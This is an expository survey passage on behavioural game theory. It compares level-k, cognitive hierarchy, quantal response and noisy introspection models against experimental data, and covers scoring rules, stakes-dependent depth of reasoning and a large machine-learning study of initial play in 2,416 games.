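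In other games, the predictions depend more on what level 0 is assumed to do. Suppose one player hides a prize in one of four boxes, the other player looks in one of them, and one box has a label that stands out. If level 0 picks at random, all four boxes are equally good for level 1, and the model does not predict which one a player will choose. If level 0 is drawn to the box that stands out, a level-1 seeker looks there and a level-1 hider avoids it. A level-2 seeker also avoids it, and a level-3 hider expects this and hides the prize there, so choosing that box can indicate either a naive player or one who reasons through several steps.

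Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a model with salient starting points to experiments of this kind in 2007, and their best fit included many players at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein doubt that these players existed. They cite Stefan Penczynski's study of the arguments that people gave in the same game. These people did not share a starting point, and few took more than two steps from their own. An assumption about level 0 that fits the choices well may therefore be misleading about how many steps people take.

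In Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, measured depth was sensitive to the starting point. In a second version of their game, a player who requested 20 would also receive the bonus if the other requested 11. This made 20 more attractive without changing the request that belongs to each of the first three levels. The share of students requesting 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent, and the share requesting 17 fell from 32 to 10 percent, apparently because the students expected more people to request 20 and stopped reasoning sooner. In a third version, every request below 20 cost the same three shekels, so going from 19 to 17 no longer meant giving up more money. Few students went beyond three steps in this version either, so the money given up with each further step was evidently not what had stopped them in the original game. Other experiments suggest, however, that people do weigh the effort of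 thinking against its benefits.

James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown instead estimated level-0 behaviour from data. Their level-0 player looks at features of each action's payoffs without predicting what anyone else will do. For example, it might favour the action with the highest possible payoff. This model predicted choices better than one that assumed level-0 players choose uniformly at random.

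Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, a thesis that Wright supervised, added noise to this kind of level-0 player and tested it on three-action games with randomly generated payoffs. The task was to predict people's choices and to infer from them how much people valued what was at stake. The level-0 model produced most of the improvement in both, and the theory of strategic reasoning built on top of it mattered less. This weakens the case for interpreting k as a measure of thinking about others, because some of what looks like a first step of reasoning may be attraction to a large payoff, which a richer level-0 model will account for. However, games with random payoffs have no obvious chain of replies like the one in the 11–20 game, so steps of reasoning may be less useful in them.

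### Learning an opponent's level

When players move in turn, a player's beliefs about the mixture of levels can change its first move. In the short centipede game described earlier, A gets $4 by taking. If A passes, it gets $2 if B takes and $16 if B passes. A level-0 B passes half the time, and every higher-level B takes. A level-1 A assumes B is level 0, so it values passing at $9 and passes. In the level-k model, a level-2 A is sure that B will take, so it takes. In the cognitive hierarchy model at τ = 1.5, a level-2 A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is level 0, and so a 20 percent chance that B will pass. It therefore values passing at $4.80 and passes.

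In a longer game, each move also reveals something about the person who made it. Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey built this into the cognitive hierarchy in 2024, by having players update their beliefs about each other's levels with Bayes' rule. Suppose a level-2 player sees the opponent pass at the start, and that a level-0 player passes half the time while a level-1 player always passes so early in the game. The probability that the opponent is level 0 falls from 0.4 to

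0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25.

The opponent now seems more likely to take the money later, which gives the player a reason to take it first. Lin and Palfrey showed that in a class of centipede games, play ends earlier under this model than when cognitive-hierarchy players choose a complete plan in advance.

### Level-k choices without level-k thinking

A person whose choice matches level 2 may not have reasoned through two steps. The same choice can come from eliminating bad actions, following a rule of thumb or guessing luckily. In the traveller's dilemma, where each cut in a claim could be read as another step, Arad and Rubinstein cite a study in which only 30 percent of players' explanations mentioned undercutting the other traveller, and most of those described just one step. Far more explanations in the 11–20 game described step-by-step reasoning, but students gave them after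 choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

Tracking what people look at avoids that problem. In 2001, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Bruno Broseta recorded which payoffs people looked up in matrix games. In the later guessing games, the computer hid the limits and targets in six boxes that players had to click open one at a time. A level-1 player needs only their own target and the partner's two limits. A level-2 player also needs their own two limits, to work out what the partner expects, and would naturally open those two boxes one after the other.

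Most people's searches were too messy to identify a rule by themselves, but they supported the earlier classification. Using guesses and searches together, and discarding doubtful cases, Costa-Gomes and Crawford reliably classified 55 of the 88 people. Of these, 44 belonged to levels 1 to 3 (only one to level 3), and ten followed the equilibrium. People who reasoned in some other way would be unlikely to make these guesses and also look up the numbers that level-k reasoning requires.

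This doesn't explain why people stop after one or two steps. In the original model, they stop because they believe that others stop sooner, but they might also be unable to go on. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained another 148 people to follow a particular rule against a computer, and the large majority learned to identify the guesses their rule required, including people trained to find the equilibrium. They took this as evidence that untrained players departed from equilibrium because of their beliefs, or perhaps their lack of training, and not because of a cognitive limit. However, they had dismissed the people who failed a comprehension test, and success after training is weak evidence of what people can do without it.

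Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, separated the two explanations without asking people about their beliefs. In a simplified form of the experiment, three players stand in a ring. The first player's payoff depends on what the second does, and the second's depends on what the third does. The third has one action that is best whatever the others do. Finding the right action takes one step in the third position, two in the second and three in the first. Someone who succeeds in the third and second positions but fails in the first looks like level 2. This person may be unable to take a third step, or may doubt that the second player will work out what the third will do.

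Jin removed the doubt by letting the second player see the other moves before choosing. The second player then only has to respond to the moves shown on the screen, and a level-2 person already assumes that others can do this. Anyone who still fails in the first position has probably reached the limit of their ability.

The actual experiment used rings of four, so Jin could also test level 3. Of 50 people who looked like level 2, Jin classified 21 as limited by ability and 21 as limited by their beliefs about others. Of 39 who looked like level 3, 20 were limited by ability and 15 by beliefs. The rest fitted neither description. The level-2 people classed as limited by beliefs also did much better on a short test of reflective thinking, which supports the division, but there was no such difference at level 3. Jin adds that the experiment may miss some people who can follow the game when the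 second player sees the moves, but struggle to imagine what that player thinks when everyone moves at once.

Choices can also understate a person's depth of reasoning. Jin notes that stated beliefs and actions in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment usually differed by one step. *Who is Strategic?* points out that a player who seems to apply a fixed rule may be acting on a belief, and may adapt after learning something about the opponent.

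Two people at the same level may therefore respond differently to a stronger opponent. Someone who stopped at two steps because they had a low opinion of the other players can take a third, but someone who had reached the limit of their reasoning can't. Jin cites a study by David Gill and Victoria Prowse of repeated guessing games, in which people with higher scores on a cognitive test adjusted to their opponents' ability and people with lower scores did not.

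## Shallow reasoning and noisy choice combined

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) describes people who make mistakes but predict each other accurately. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe people who predict each other badly but, above level 0, always choose the best action given their predictions. Two earlier results suggest that neither description is complete. Shallow reasoning can't explain the claims of 300 in the traveller's dilemma, because no belief justifies them, but they are easy to understand as mistakes that cost four cents. QRE can't explain why most column players chose Left, their worst action, but a naive guess about what Row would do can.

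A good model may not need both shallow reasoning and payoff-sensitive error. Rogers and colleagues noted that cognitive hierarchy and QRE often make similar predictions. In a cognitive hierarchy, players can appear to make fewer errors when errors would lose them more payoff, even though nobody above level 0 makes errors. If shallow reasoning and payoff-sensitive error were two descriptions of the same pattern, a model with both would predict no better than a model with one.

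### Quantal level-k

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed a combined model in 1994, which later authors call quantal level-k. It has three levels. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players respond quantally to level 0, with precision λ₁. Level-2 players respond quantally, with precision λ₂, to what they expect from level 1, but they may be wrong about how precise level-1 players are. If μ is the precision that they attribute to level 1, and Q(s; λ) is the quantal response to behaviour s, then

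s₁ = Q(s₀; λ₁)

s₂ = Q(ŝ₁; λ₂), where ŝ₁ = Q(s₀; μ).

The predicted probability of an action a is the average over the three levels,

P(a) = α₀s₀(a) + α₁s₁(a) + α₂s₂(a),

where the α's are the shares of the levels and add up to one. The model therefore has five parameters: α₁, α₂, λ₁, λ₂ and μ.

In the asymmetric matching-pennies game, with all three precisions at 1, a level-1 Row expects Column to choose Left half the time and chooses Top 82 percent of the time. A level-1 Column expects Row to choose Top half the time, which makes Left and Right equally good, so Column chooses each half the time. A level-2 Column expects Top 82 percent of the time and chooses Left 35 percent of the time. A level-2 Row expects Left half the time, as a level-1 Row does, and so also chooses Top 82 percent of the time. An observer who sees only Row's choices in this game therefore cannot tell whether Row is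 level-1 or level-2, however many choices there are.

The same percentages appeared in the back-and-forth calculation of the QRE. Quantal level-k players stop after one or two steps of that calculation, while QRE players behave as if they had finished it. In a population with equal numbers at each level, Row players choose Top 71 percent of the time and Column players choose Left 45 percent of the time. The QRE gives 72 and 39 percent, so Row's overall choices would hardly distinguish these two theories either.

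The level-2 prediction also depends on μ, the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players. If μ is only 0.2, a level-2 Column expects Top to be played 57 percent of the time and chooses Left 46 percent of the time. A level-2 player who believes others are imprecise can therefore look almost like a level-1 player.

### Quantal cognitive hierarchy and noisy introspection

In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, players respond quantally to a mixture of all the levels below them:

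s_k = Q(Σ_{h<k} g_k(h) s_h; λ).

The weights g_k(h) are the same as in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy. In the simplest version, everyone has the same λ and knows it, and the levels follow a Poisson distribution, which leaves two parameters, τ and λ. Colin Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey used this version in a 2016 study of auctions.

At τ = 1.12 and λ = 1, a level-2 Column thinks that 47 percent of row players are level 0 and the rest level 1. It therefore expects Top 67 percent of the time and chooses Left 42 percent of the time. A level-2 Column in the quantal level-k model would choose the same way if it believed level-1 players had a precision of just under 0.5. Underestimating the precision of level-1 players can thus have the same effect on choices as allowing for some level-0 players.

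In 2004, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt combined the two ideas differently in a model they called noisy introspection. It has no fixed number of steps. Row's choice depends on a guess about Column's choice, which depends on a guess about what Column expects from Row, and so on, with more noise at each step. The precision is λ₀ for Row's own choice, λ₀/t for the first guess, λ₀/t² for the second, and so on, where t is greater than 1. Far enough along the chain, the guesses are close to random whatever they are based on, so the model gives a single prediction.

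With λ₀ = 1 and t = 2, Row chooses Top 80 percent of the time and Column chooses Left 41 percent of the time. Moving the fifth guess in the chain from one extreme to the other changes each figure by less than one percentage point. If t is very large, even the first guess is random and the player behaves like level 1. As t falls towards 1, the prediction in this game approaches the QRE.

| Model, with own precision at 1 | Top | Left |
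|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 50% |
| Level 2, quantal level-k | 82% | 35% |
| Level 2, quantal cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.12) | 82% | 42% |
| Noisy introspection (t = 2) | 80% | 41% |
| QRE | 72% | 39% |

All players in the noisy introspection model follow the same probabilities. The model may describe a population well, but it has no individual levels of reasoning for an observer to infer.

### Five models on ten data sets

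Wright and Leyton-Brown made the broadest comparison of these models, published in its final form in 2017. They checked all 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the models and found 24 relevant studies. Only nine compared more than one of the models, and none of those included quantal level-k.

They therefore collected ten published data sets, including those of Goeree and Holt, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, and Rogers and colleagues. The data covered 142 two-player games and about 14,000 choices. They used them to compare QRE, level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and noisy introspection. Players who always best responded could not have made many of the observed choices, so the level-k players were also given a fixed chance of error, regardless of how much the error reduced their payoff.

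A model with more parameters can fit old data better without predicting new data better. To guard against this, Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games into ten parts, chose the parameters that best fitted nine of them, and scored the model on the tenth. They did this with each part as the test, and repeated the procedure with ten different random divisions. The models' ranks on the fitted games matched their ranks on the test games only 45 percent of the time.

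Wright and Leyton-Brown scored each model by the likelihood it gave to the choices people actually made. Nash equilibrium fails this test because in 82 percent of the games somebody chose an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium. They therefore added a chance of random choice to it, and in the version that fitted best, random choice made up well over half of the prediction.

Quantal level-k predicted the pooled data best. It made the test choices about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely as random choice would, compared with about 10⁹⁰ times for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy. These ratios are so large because they combine the probabilities of roughly 1,400 choices, the average size of a test part. For a typical choice, the cognitive hierarchy raises the probability by about 16 percent over random guessing, and quantal level-k raises it by about 20 percent. In a game with three actions,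 the chosen action would get a probability of about 39 percent under the cognitive hierarchy and 40 percent under quantal level-k, compared with 33 percent under random guessing. Quantal level-k's advantage is almost certainly real, but it is small for any one choice.

Among the other models, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy scored about the same on most data sets, and both did better than QRE and noisy introspection on the pooled data. The models of error did better on some individual data sets, and the models of limited depth did better on others. No model did significantly better than quantal level-k on six of the ten data sets.

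Wright and Leyton-Brown's earlier draft, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior* (2012), pooled equal numbers of choices from nine data sets, and QRE ranked above both level-k and the cognitive hierarchy. Quantal level-k came first both times, but the ranking of the simpler models evidently depends on the sample and on how one divides it.

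Quantal level-k has five parameters and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy has only one, so the two models differ in more than their treatment of error. Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested 29 variations on quantal level-k, some of which allow a cleaner comparison. The last column of the table gives each model's advantage over random choice as a power of ten, so 87.4 means 10^87.4.

| Model | Parameters | Power of ten |
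|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1, with noise | 2 | 87.4 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy, without noise | 1 | about 90 |
| Levels 0 to 2, with one shared precision | 3 | 104.8 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
| Levels 0 to 3, with free beliefs about others' precision | 7 | 113.5 |

Adding only noise to the Poisson cognitive hierarchy multiplies the likelihood by about 10²⁰, and adding level 2 to a noisy model that stops at level 1 multiplies it by about 10¹⁷. Noise and step-by-step reasoning therefore each improve predictions a good deal when the model already includes the other, which would be surprising if they described the same thing. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that step-by-step reasoning is a real mental process. They are less sure about payoff-sensitive error, which may only be a better approximation than error that ignores payoffs.

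### What the fitted parameters mean

Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for the cognitive hierarchy model, and many later papers treated it as an established finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown checked it by calculating a posterior for τ from a uniform prior between 0 and 10. *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models* (2012) used nine data sets and found a probability of more than 99 percent that τ lies between 0.51 and 0.59. With the ten data sets of the 2017 study, the corresponding range was 0.70 to 0.76. The introduction to the published article still gives the older range, but its analysis gives the newer one.

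Both ranges are far below 1.5, but they do not overlap. Each is narrow because it was estimated from thousands of choices, assuming that the model is true and that one τ applies to every game. The difference between the two samples is probably a better guide to how much τ might change in a new set of games. Medians for the individual data sets also varied, though all but two were below 1.

A low τ can reflect errors as well as shallow reasoning. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players make errors, so the model counts errors by more thoughtful people as level-0 play. At τ = 0.73, 48 percent of players are at level 0, compared with 22 percent at τ = 1.5. When Wright and Leyton-Brown let everyone make errors, in the Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, their estimate of τ rose to 1.12, which puts 33 percent at level 0. A planner that used one model's τ in the other would therefore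 misjudge how many people reason at all.

The parameters of quantal level-k were stranger. In the 2012 analysis, level-1 players had a precision of 3.1 and level-2 players only 0.18, which would mean that the players who reasoned further were seventeen times less sensitive to payoffs. Level 2 was also more common than level 1. The 2017 analysis reversed both results, with precisions of 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2, and shares of 32, 42 and 26 percent for levels 0, 1 and 2. But in both analyses, level-2 players greatly underestimated the precision of level-1 players. In 2017 they took it to be 0.05, less than a third of the estimated value.

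People may really make this mistake, perhaps because reasoning through two steps is tiring. But as the matching-pennies example showed, a low μ can also represent the belief that some opponents are at level 0, which is the interpretation Stahl and Wilson preferred. If they are right, a model that includes this belief directly should do as well with fewer parameters. The Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy is such a model, and it does slightly better with only two. Most of the models that scored best for their number of parameters shared its main features, in which players respond to all lower levels, all have the same precision and know each other's precision. A few models with seven or more parameters scored higher, but their scores varied much more across divisions of the data.

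Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 as starting values. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.20, a person picks the better of two actions 73 percent of the time if it is worth five cents more and 88 percent of the time if it is worth ten cents more. In 2012 they had recommended a four-parameter version that estimated the shares of levels 0 to 3 separately. That version clearly beat the Poisson version on the older data but only equalled it on the newer data.

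The large share of level-0 players is harder to confirm. Other researchers had estimated shares from 0 to 42 percent. Part of the difference may come from the method, since several of them followed each person through a series of games, while Wright and Leyton-Brown treated each choice as if a different person had made it. The estimate also depends on how the model treats errors. In their level-k model, a random error looks the same as a level-0 choice, so the share of level-0 players could be anywhere from 1 to 42 percent. In quantal level-k, errors are less likely the more payoff they lose, while level-0 choices don't depend on payoffs, which narrows the range to between 29 and 35 percent. This narrower range depends on the assumption that errors follow the logit formula.

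### From a crowd to one person

The ten data sets cover a narrow range of situations. Every game had two players, and in 108 of the 142 each player had exactly three actions. Almost all were payoff tables with no story. Wright and Leyton-Brown did not test games with more players, but they expect similar results because earlier work suggests that people treat several opponents as a single opponent. They also left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, which provide some of the clearest evidence for distinct levels, because games with hundreds of actions took too long to compute.

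The study covers only initial play and suggests that equilibrium theories may do better once people have had time to learn. It tested models on new games, but the data used for fitting could include the same people's choices in other games, and all the games came from the same ten studies. A model that passes these tests may still fail in a different population, or in games that were not designed to test theories of reasoning. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues have since collected a much larger data set, which makes it easier to study how behaviour changes from game to game.

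The most important limit for a planner is that the estimates describe a crowd, not individuals. A share of 42 percent for level 1 could mean that 42 percent of people always reason one step ahead, or that everybody does so 42 percent of the time. An analysis that treats every choice as anonymous cannot distinguish these. Watching someone for a while helps to predict their next choice if each person has a fixed level, but not if everyone switches levels at random from one choice to the next. In the second case, the planner can do no better than use the crowd average.

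### Choosing a score

Wright and Leyton-Brown called likelihood the most suitable score they knew of, but admitted that its units are hard to interpret and that its values can't be compared between data sets. They later worked with d'Eon and Greenwood on *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023), where they asked which properties a score should have and which of the usual scores have them.

The textbook argument for likelihood assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which is rarely the case for simple models of behaviour. When none is true, statisticians call the set of models misspecified, and the task is to choose among models that are all wrong. d'Eon and colleagues argue that if two predictions err in the same direction for every action, the one that is never further off and sometimes closer should get the better score, both on the data at hand and, on average, on new data.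 They also want the score to depend only on the proportions of people choosing each action, to improve when those proportions move closer to the prediction, and to equal zero when the prediction is perfect.

Suppose six of ten people defect and four cooperate. The error rate is the average probability that a model gives to actions people did not take. It is 48 percent for a model that predicts exactly this split, but only 40 percent for a model that predicts everybody defects, so it favours exaggerated predictions. The log-likelihood depends on the sample size, so its penalty doubles if the experimenter tests twenty people and finds the same proportions, even though the prediction is just as good.

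Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of people removes that fault but leaves another. A model that predicts a 60–40 split gets a better score when the real split is 90–10 than when it is 60–40. The Brier score, which averages the squared distance between the prediction and each person's choice, has the same problem. d'Eon and colleagues proved that so does every score that is calculated for each choice separately and then averaged. They still consider such scores suitable for fitting parameters, but not for reporting how well the model performs.

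A model also gets a likelihood of zero if it rules out any observed action, so even one that gets every other proportion right scores no better than one that is wrong about everything. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore had to add a chance of random choice to Nash equilibrium, which meant they were no longer testing the original theory.

d'Eon and colleagues recommend squared error instead. If f(a) is the predicted share of people choosing action a and p(a) the observed share, the score is

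Σₐ [f(a) − p(a)]².

It has all the properties they ask for. A predicted 60–40 split scores 0 if the real split is 60–40 and 0.18 if the real split is 90–10.

These objections probably have little effect on the 2017 ranking of the noisy models, because those models never give an action zero probability and all were tested on the same choices. But likelihood and squared error can still rank two models differently when one predicts too low a probability and the other too high. Suppose 2 percent of drivers refuse to yield, and one model predicts 0.01 percent and another 10 percent. Squared error favours the first model because its prediction is closer, but likelihood favours the second because the first gives almost no probability to the refusals that do occur. The second model may well be the safer choice for a planner that could cause a serious crash by overlooking a driver who won't yield.

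## Depth and error that vary with the game and the stakes

The models compared so far use the same parameters in every game. Wright and Leyton-Brown, for example, fitted a single τ and λ to 142 games. But people may think harder when more money is at stake, and make more mistakes when a game is difficult. If so, a depth or precision measured in one game may be wrong for another.

### When to stop thinking

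Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, applied this idea to depth. In their model, whose final version Alaoui and Penta (2016) published two years later, people act as if they weigh the cost of each further step of reasoning against its value. The cost of the k-th step, c(k), reflects a person's ability, and its value, v(k), depends on the payoffs. The person stops at the first k for which

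c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Suppose the first four steps of reasoning take 2, 5, 9 and 12 units of effort, and every later step takes only 1 because by then the person has seen the pattern. If each step is worth 6 units of effort, the person stops after two. If each is worth 10, the person stops after three and never reaches the easy steps. If each is worth 13, the person follows the reasoning to its end. People in this model look only one step ahead, since they can't know what they would learn from thoughts they haven't had yet.

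In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) worked out the conditions under which a person stops reasoning as if they had weighed the benefit of thinking further against its cost. They do not claim that anyone actually does this calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the conditions weak and intuitive. The conditions can fail, for example when people choke under pressure and reason worse because more is at stake.

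The stopping point only sets an upper limit on the level at which a person plays. Someone who has taken four steps, but expects the opponent to stop after one, will play at level 2. In general,

level played = the smaller of the person's own limit and 1 + the level expected of the opponent.

People play at their own limit against an opponent who seems cleverer, because they can't work out what the opponent would do with more steps of reasoning. The observed level of reasoning therefore depends on a person's ability, the stakes, and the person's opinion of the opponent. Jin's ring games separated ability from beliefs about others, but did not vary the stakes.

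### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who made the same request each received ten extra tokens. This makes 11 the best reply to 11 and stops the chain of replies from starting again at 20. The bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, and each token was worth five euro cents. The best replies are the same under both bonuses (19 to 20, 18 to 19, and so on), so the larger bonus should raise the value of each step of reasoning without changing the effort it takes.

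They also divided the students into two groups, to change what players believed about their opponents. In half of the sessions, one group studied maths and sciences and the other studied humanities. In the other half, the groups were high and low scorers on a test of logic and game theory. Students played against members of their own group and of the other group. In a third treatment, they played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The table shows the average requests.

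| Player | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | Same group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| | Other group, playing each other | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | Same group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| | Other group, playing each other | 16.9 | 15.5 |

All six averages fell by a statistically significant amount when the bonus rose. In most treatments, the most common requests moved from 19 and 18 to 18 and 17, one step further down the chain. Alaoui and Penta conclude that students reasoned further because they had more to gain.

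Guessing may explain some of the lowest averages, and so part of the shift. Someone who picks a number at random will request 15.5 on average, and in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment most of the students who requested less than 17 had not reasoned further. However, guessing would not explain why the most common requests moved by one step.

A larger bonus can also change a player's best choice without making them reason more deeply. Suppose a player expects 35 percent of opponents to request 20, 40 percent to request 19 and 25 percent to request 18. With the smaller bonus, requesting 19 earns 30 tokens on average and requesting 18 earns 28.5. With the larger bonus, 19 earns 51 and 18 earns 52.5, so the player should switch. A model with mixed beliefs can explain this switch, but the standard level-k model can't, because its players are certain of what the opponent will do.

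The comparison between opponents avoids this problem because the payoffs stay the same. With the smaller bonus, the science students and high scorers requested more, and so played at a lower level, when they faced the other group. The increase from 17.3 to 17.7 was only weakly significant, but the one from 17.3 to 18.0 was clear. With the larger bonus, the opponent made no consistent difference, perhaps because these students expected everyone to think hard for 80 tokens. The humanities students and low scorers did not adjust to their opponents at either bonus.

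These students also made lower requests than the other group in every treatment. They may have guessed more often or expected more of their opponents, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations. If the requests were taken as a measure of ability, humanities students and low scorers would appear to reason further than scientists and high scorers.

Higher stakes might deepen a player's own reasoning, or only make the player expect deeper reasoning from the opponent. Experimenters can test this by offering a player the large bonus against a number that someone else chose when playing for the small one. If the player still goes lower, the opponent's incentives can't be the reason. They can also explain the whole chain of replies, down to 11, and see whether the player then chooses differently against someone who has not been given the explanation. *Reasoning about others' reasoning*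 (2020) used both methods. In some treatments many players had reached the limit of their own reasoning, while a significant fraction of players took account of other people's incentives. The study concludes that neither cognitive limits nor beliefs alone determine the level at which people play.

Alaoui and Penta also applied their model to Goeree and Holt's experiments. In the traveller's dilemma, they value each step of reasoning at the most a player could gain by abandoning the claim they currently favour. For a player who starts at 300, this is 9 cents when the penalty is 5 cents and 359 cents when it is 180. If the fifth step takes more than 9 cents' worth of effort, and no step takes as much as 180 cents' worth, the player will claim at least 296 in the first case and 180 in the second. Most of the students' claims fit these predictions. However, a level-1 player who expects random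 claims would also choose about 290 in the first case and 180 in the second, so this game is weak evidence that the penalty changed how far anyone reasoned.

The matching-pennies games are a more demanding test. Alaoui and Penta used the game with the 320-cent payoff to estimate that 32 percent of players belonged to the less sophisticated of two types, then used that estimate to predict play in other games. When the payoff was 44 cents, their model predicted that 84 percent of column players would choose Left, and 80 percent did. In a coordination game, it predicted that 83 percent of row players would choose the action with the highest possible payoff, and 96 percent did. These predictions are good for a model with a single fitted number, but they also depend on assumptions about where people start reasoning and what they believe about the two types.

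If further steps of reasoning take effort, people who reason more deeply should take longer. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite two studies that found this. Gill and Rosokha also found that depth can change with experience. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and classified them by the strategies they chose and what they believed others would choose. Students were more likely to be level 2, and less likely to be level 1, in the last game than in the first. Nagel had found little sign of such a change, but her groups played only four rounds.

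### Precision across 2,416 games

Alaoui and Penta assume that people can always find the best response to a given belief, so only depth varies in their model. The largest study of initial play so far, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that precision also varies a great deal. The researchers generated 2,416 games with two actions for each player and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. They recruited 4,900 Americans through an online platform and asked each to play 20 of the games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. The 4,673 people who finished made 93,460 choices. Each point was worth one cent, and each person received the payoff from one randomly chosen game.

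Zhu and colleagues measured each model's completeness, which compares its improvement over random guessing with that of a flexible machine-learned benchmark. If E is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares of people choosing an action, then

completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_benchmark).

Zhu and colleagues used as their benchmark a neural network that predicted the share of people choosing each action from a game's eight payoffs, with no theory of how people reason. Random guessing had an error of 0.0875, the network 0.0073, and a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion 0.0218. The level-1 model therefore achieved 82 percent of the network's reduction in error, a share called its completeness. They averaged this figure with the same calculation for R², the share of the variation between games that a model accounts for. They tested every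 model on games they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Parameters that vary between games | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 22% |
| Level 1 | None | 82% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about others' precision | None | 86% |
| Level 1 | Own precision | 91% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about others' precision | Own precision and that belief | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | Depth, own precision and belief about others' precision | 97% |

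All the models except Nash equilibrium include noise and risk aversion. The figure for Nash equilibrium is generous. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) put it at 24 percent, calculated from R² alone. By squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than random guessing, at 0.1625, probably because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action.

A model with a completeness of 100 percent predicts as well as this particular network, but not necessarily perfectly. There were about 39 choices per game, so even predictions that used the true probabilities would have had an error of roughly 0.004 through chance. A better network could therefore lower every model's completeness, but only by a few points.

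### A neural network inside a behavioural model

The models in the lower half of the table combine a neural network with the formulas of quantal level-k. Choices follow the logit formula, with the precision written as η. Zhu and colleagues sometimes call η noisiness, even though a larger value means less noise. They also replace expected payoff with expected utility, using the function U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α. This allows for risk aversion, because when α is positive each extra point is worth less than the one before.

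A conventional model uses the same η in every game. In the new models, the network computes η for each game from its eight payoffs, and the formula uses that value to produce choice probabilities. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match what people did, without using any "correct" values of η. A second network can supply the player's belief about the opponent's precision. This kind of training can't gradually adjust a player's level, which is a whole number, so a third network produces the shares of players at levels 0 to 3.

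One of their example games shows how much η can matter. Row's payoff comes first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 Row expects Column to play C and D equally often, so B's expected payoff is only one point higher than A's. A level-2 Row expects C more often, because a level-1 Column expects 11 points from C and 4.5 from D. With no risk aversion and the same precision for both players, a level-2 Row chooses B 65 percent of the time if the network outputs an η of 0.1, and 98 percent if it outputs 0.3.

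This flexibility makes the high scores less impressive. When there are only two actions, some η can produce any split in which most people choose the action that the model ranks higher. The model is still constrained, because the network has to predict a suitable η for games it has not seen. It did this well on 500 further games with new players.

The results are also much clearer about precision than about depth. With fixed parameters and a separate belief about others' precision, level 2, level 3 and QRE all had completeness scores between 86 and 87 percent in the preprint. When players' own precision and their belief about others' precision both varied, the scores were 96, 94 and 95 percent. Completeness therefore barely distinguishes two-step reasoning from equilibrium play. In games with two actions, the levels differ little because higher levels soon repeat the choices of lower ones.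 Zhu and colleagues also left out games like matching pennies, which have no equilibrium without randomising.

Letting depth vary raised completeness by only one point, but there was little room for improvement. On the 500 new games, it reduced squared error by about a fifth, from 0.0102 to 0.0081. Depth may therefore vary between games too, though a mixture of levels also gives the model more ways to fit the data.

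Zhu and colleagues conclude that a game affects people's ability to choose well more than their ability to predict others. In the preprint, a level-2 model reached 94 percent when only players' own precision varied, and 74 percent when only their beliefs about others' precision varied. But the model in which nothing varied reached 86 percent, and the more flexible 74 percent model could in principle have made the same predictions. Part of the gap probably comes from a poorly trained network.

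On average, players' own η was 9.28, and the η they attributed to others was 1.09. These values can't be compared with λ in other studies because their units depend on the utility function. People seem to treat others as much less precise than themselves, but the low value may instead represent a belief that some opponents choose at random, as it may for Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-2 players.

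### What makes a game complex

To find out which games made people imprecise, Zhu and colleagues related each game's fitted η to its features. They used LASSO regression, which drops features that contribute little. The result is a complexity index that can be calculated from the payoffs.

The index is much lower when an equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, presumably because that outcome is easy to spot. It is higher when finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, when a player's own payoffs vary more, and when the player's highest possible payoff exceeds the opponent's. It also rises with a feature called excess dissimilarity, which measures how far each action's advantages in different columns cancel out. If A pays a and b, and B pays c and d, excess dissimilarity is

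(|a − c| + |b − d|)/2 − |(a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2|.

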